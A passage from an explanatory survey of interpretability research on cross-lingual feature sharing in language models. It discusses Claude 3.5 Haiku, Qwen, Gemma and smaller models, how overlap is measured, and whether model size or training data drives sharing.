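The antonym prompts and the three other sets of translated prompts were too few to measure sharing in general, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared whole paragraphs. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then calculated the feature overlap:

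feature overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in either text

As an invented example, suppose an English paragraph activates 400 features at some layer, its Chinese translation activates 350, and 150 features are active in both. Together they activate 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 distinct features, so the overlap is 150/600 = 0.25.

Some features are active on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs overlap a little. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. If two unrelated paragraphs have the same numbers of active features as the original and its translation but share 50 of them, their overlap is 50/700 = 0.07. The difference between 0.25 and 0.07 then comes from what the original and its translation have in common.

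The measure is crude. It counts a feature active on one word as much as one active throughout the paragraph, and it can't reach 1 when the two texts activate different numbers of features. Even if all 350 Chinese features in the example were also active in English, the overlap would be 350/400 = 0.88. The numbers are therefore better for comparing layers and models than for measuring how much of a model's processing is shared.

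### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model

The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, which fits the antonym circuit, where language-specific features process the input words and determine the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the increase was most notable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. These pairs are also the most informative, because English and French texts share many names and word fragments, which can activate the same features without any shared concept.

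Lindsey and colleagues describe the other model only as smaller and less capable. It is probably the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method, because the acknowledgements list that model and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the models the research targeted.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does. Anthropic does not specify which layers or language pairs this covers, or whether it subtracted the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Subtracting it could change the ratio a lot. If the smaller model had an overlap of 0.15 in the invented example, Haiku's 0.25 would be 1.7 times as high. After subtracting 0.07 from both, it would be 2.25 times as high.

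Ameisen made the scale claim more broadly on the Latent Space podcast, saying that "bigger models share even more" and that this might be part of why they are smarter. He expects a better model to share concepts because a model that learned each language independently would have to relearn everything for each one. He expects the same of programming languages, where a model that has learned what an "if" statement is in Python could reuse the idea in Java. On O'Reilly's podcast, he called sharing "clearly the optimal thing to do" because it avoids repeating every concept.

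This argument explains why models share features at all, but not why larger ones would share more. A small model has the least room for duplicate features, so by this argument it should share the most. Larger models might still share more if small ones learn some languages too poorly to connect their words to the right concepts. The cause would then be how well a model has learned each language, which depends on its training data as well as its size.

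### Differences in the feature sets

Each model needs its own set of features, and the overlap depends on how finely that set divides concepts. In the invented example, a finer feature set for the same model could split 50 of the 150 shared features into English and Chinese versions. The two texts would still activate 400 and 350 features, but only 100 would be active in both, so the overlap would fall from 0.25 to 100/650 = 0.15.

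Splitting makes the measured overlap for each model a lower bound, but the measured difference between the models could be too small or too large. If the feature set for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits concepts more finely than the smaller model's, the true difference is larger than the measured one. If it splits them less finely, some of the measured difference comes from the difference in splitting.

The measured share of features common to several languages can depend heavily on how the features are trained. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two feature sets on the same layers of the same models. They trained the first only to reconstruct the model's internal states, and the second also to activate similar features for the same problem in different languages. At layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a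 small open model from Alibaba, 18% of the active features were shared between languages in the first set and 45% in the second.

### Differences in training data

More training can increase sharing without any change in model size. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM-1B, an open multilingual model, through its training. At successive stages, the researchers compared the ten features that most influenced each task in different languages. The overlap increased during training. It was generally higher among languages with a common script, such as English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, than for Arabic and Hindi.

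Late in training, Arabic shared more features than Hindi, although Hindi is related to the European languages and Arabic is not. The researchers suggest one reason may be that Arabic made up 5% of the training data and Hindi only 2%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's advantage on the Chinese pairs could also come from more training on Chinese text, or from more training overall.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues most directly tested the effect of training data in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

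Harrasse and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and gave every feature a multilingual score:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Here p₁ to p₅ are the proportions of the feature's activity in each of the five languages. A feature active only in German scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

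Shared middle layers therefore require neither a dominant language nor a large model, since these models are tiny by current standards. Increasing the proportion of English raised the overlap between other languages' features and English ones from 77% to 84%. The non-English languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. Model size was held constant, so the rise is clearly an effect of the data, although it is much smaller than the doubling that Anthropic reports for Claude.

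In the late layers, a few features for each language determine the output language, and some of them are active on more than half of all tokens in that language. When the researchers switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language became much more likely, but they usually had to make further changes to get exactly the right word. They also found early features for the output language, such as the quotation-mark features in Claude, but only in some contexts.

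Harrasse and colleagues did not find the rise and fall in multilingual scores in four smaller models with 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, and they suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But these models learned from translated children's stories, not web text, and four layers leave little room for separate stages. The rise and fall did appear in Llama-3.2-1B, which is several times larger than the 12-layer models. This suggests that the pattern carries over to a larger model, but not that sharing keeps growing with size.

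### Models of different sizes from one family

Models from the same family offer a fairer test of size because they usually have more in common than models from different developers. Bogdanov and Huang compared Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B, and also tested three models from other families. They gave each model 250 school maths problems in six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese). They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six, with reasoning they could extract.

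Their features come from sparse autoencoders with exactly 128 features active at each token. They compared positions at the same distance from the end of the reasoning and counted what fraction of the 128 features was active in both languages. This gives higher numbers than Lindsey and colleagues' overlap formula. If half of the features are shared, the fraction is 0.5, while the formula gives 64/192 = 0.33. The ranges below cover the layers studied and come from the feature sets trained only to reconstruct the model's states.

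| Model | Parameters | Problems kept, of 250 | Active features shared between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 151 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 202 | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 60 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 63 | 1–17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 137 | 87–96% |

The larger Qwen model did not share more features across languages than the smaller one. Sharing rose with depth at a similar rate in both, and in the deepest layer studied it was higher in the smaller model. The differences between model families were far bigger, even among models of similar size. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture seems to matter more than scale, but the families also differ in training data, so either could be the cause.

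The table partly supports Ameisen's suggestion that sharing makes models smarter. Llama and Phi shared the fewest features and solved the fewest problems in all six languages. But Qwen3-4B solved many more problems than Qwen3-1.7B without sharing more features, and Gemma solved fewer than either.

Gemma's figure is also misleading because the model shares about 90% of its active features even between different problems, so most of the overlap has nothing to do with the meaning of a particular problem. The Claude study's comparison with unrelated paragraphs guards against this. Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features were interchangeable by replacing the features' activation values in one language with their values in another. In layer 15 of Gemma, where 96% of the features were shared, this changed the model's most likely next token in 63% of cases, which suggests that a feature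 can be active in two languages and still carry different information in each.

A wider comparison within the same family gives the scale claim more support. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B on toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages. For each language and layer, the researchers picked the ten features whose frequency differed most between toxic and harmless texts, and measured how much these features overlapped between languages. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and among closely related languages, especially European ones. The larger model had "somewhat stronger and more stable overlap overall". Features picked from English texts could also detect toxic text in many other languages, especially in the larger model.

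The 8B model's feature set was twice as large, at about 64,000 features. A larger set tends to split concepts more finely and reduce the overlap, so splitting is unlikely to explain the increase. But ten features about a single topic are a narrow sample. The two Qwen results may also differ because the jump in size from 1.7B to 8B is larger than from 1.7B to 4B, or because recognising toxic text depends on different features from solving maths problems.

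### Shared features and unequal performance

Sun and colleagues translated 82,020 multi-hop questions from English into seven other languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a sample of them. The model answered 23.0% correctly in English, 20.0% in Italian, 19.4% in Chinese, 11.6% in Arabic and 8.8% in Hebrew.

The researchers traced the neurons and attention heads behind these answers and found many important neurons that were active in several languages, such as neurons that represented the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic. But when they asked for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, the model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. In Italian, it had activated neurons for Canada. When the researchers suppressed these and strongly amplified the "America" neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too. It could therefore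 find the capital in Italian once it had the right country, so the error was in the first hop, identifying the country.

Sun and colleagues attribute such failures to attention heads that the model uses in all the languages but that select the wrong information in some. To test this, they retrained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese doubled from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the average over all eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, but Hebrew improved by less than half a percentage point. The test only weakly supports their explanation, because retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining the top 40.
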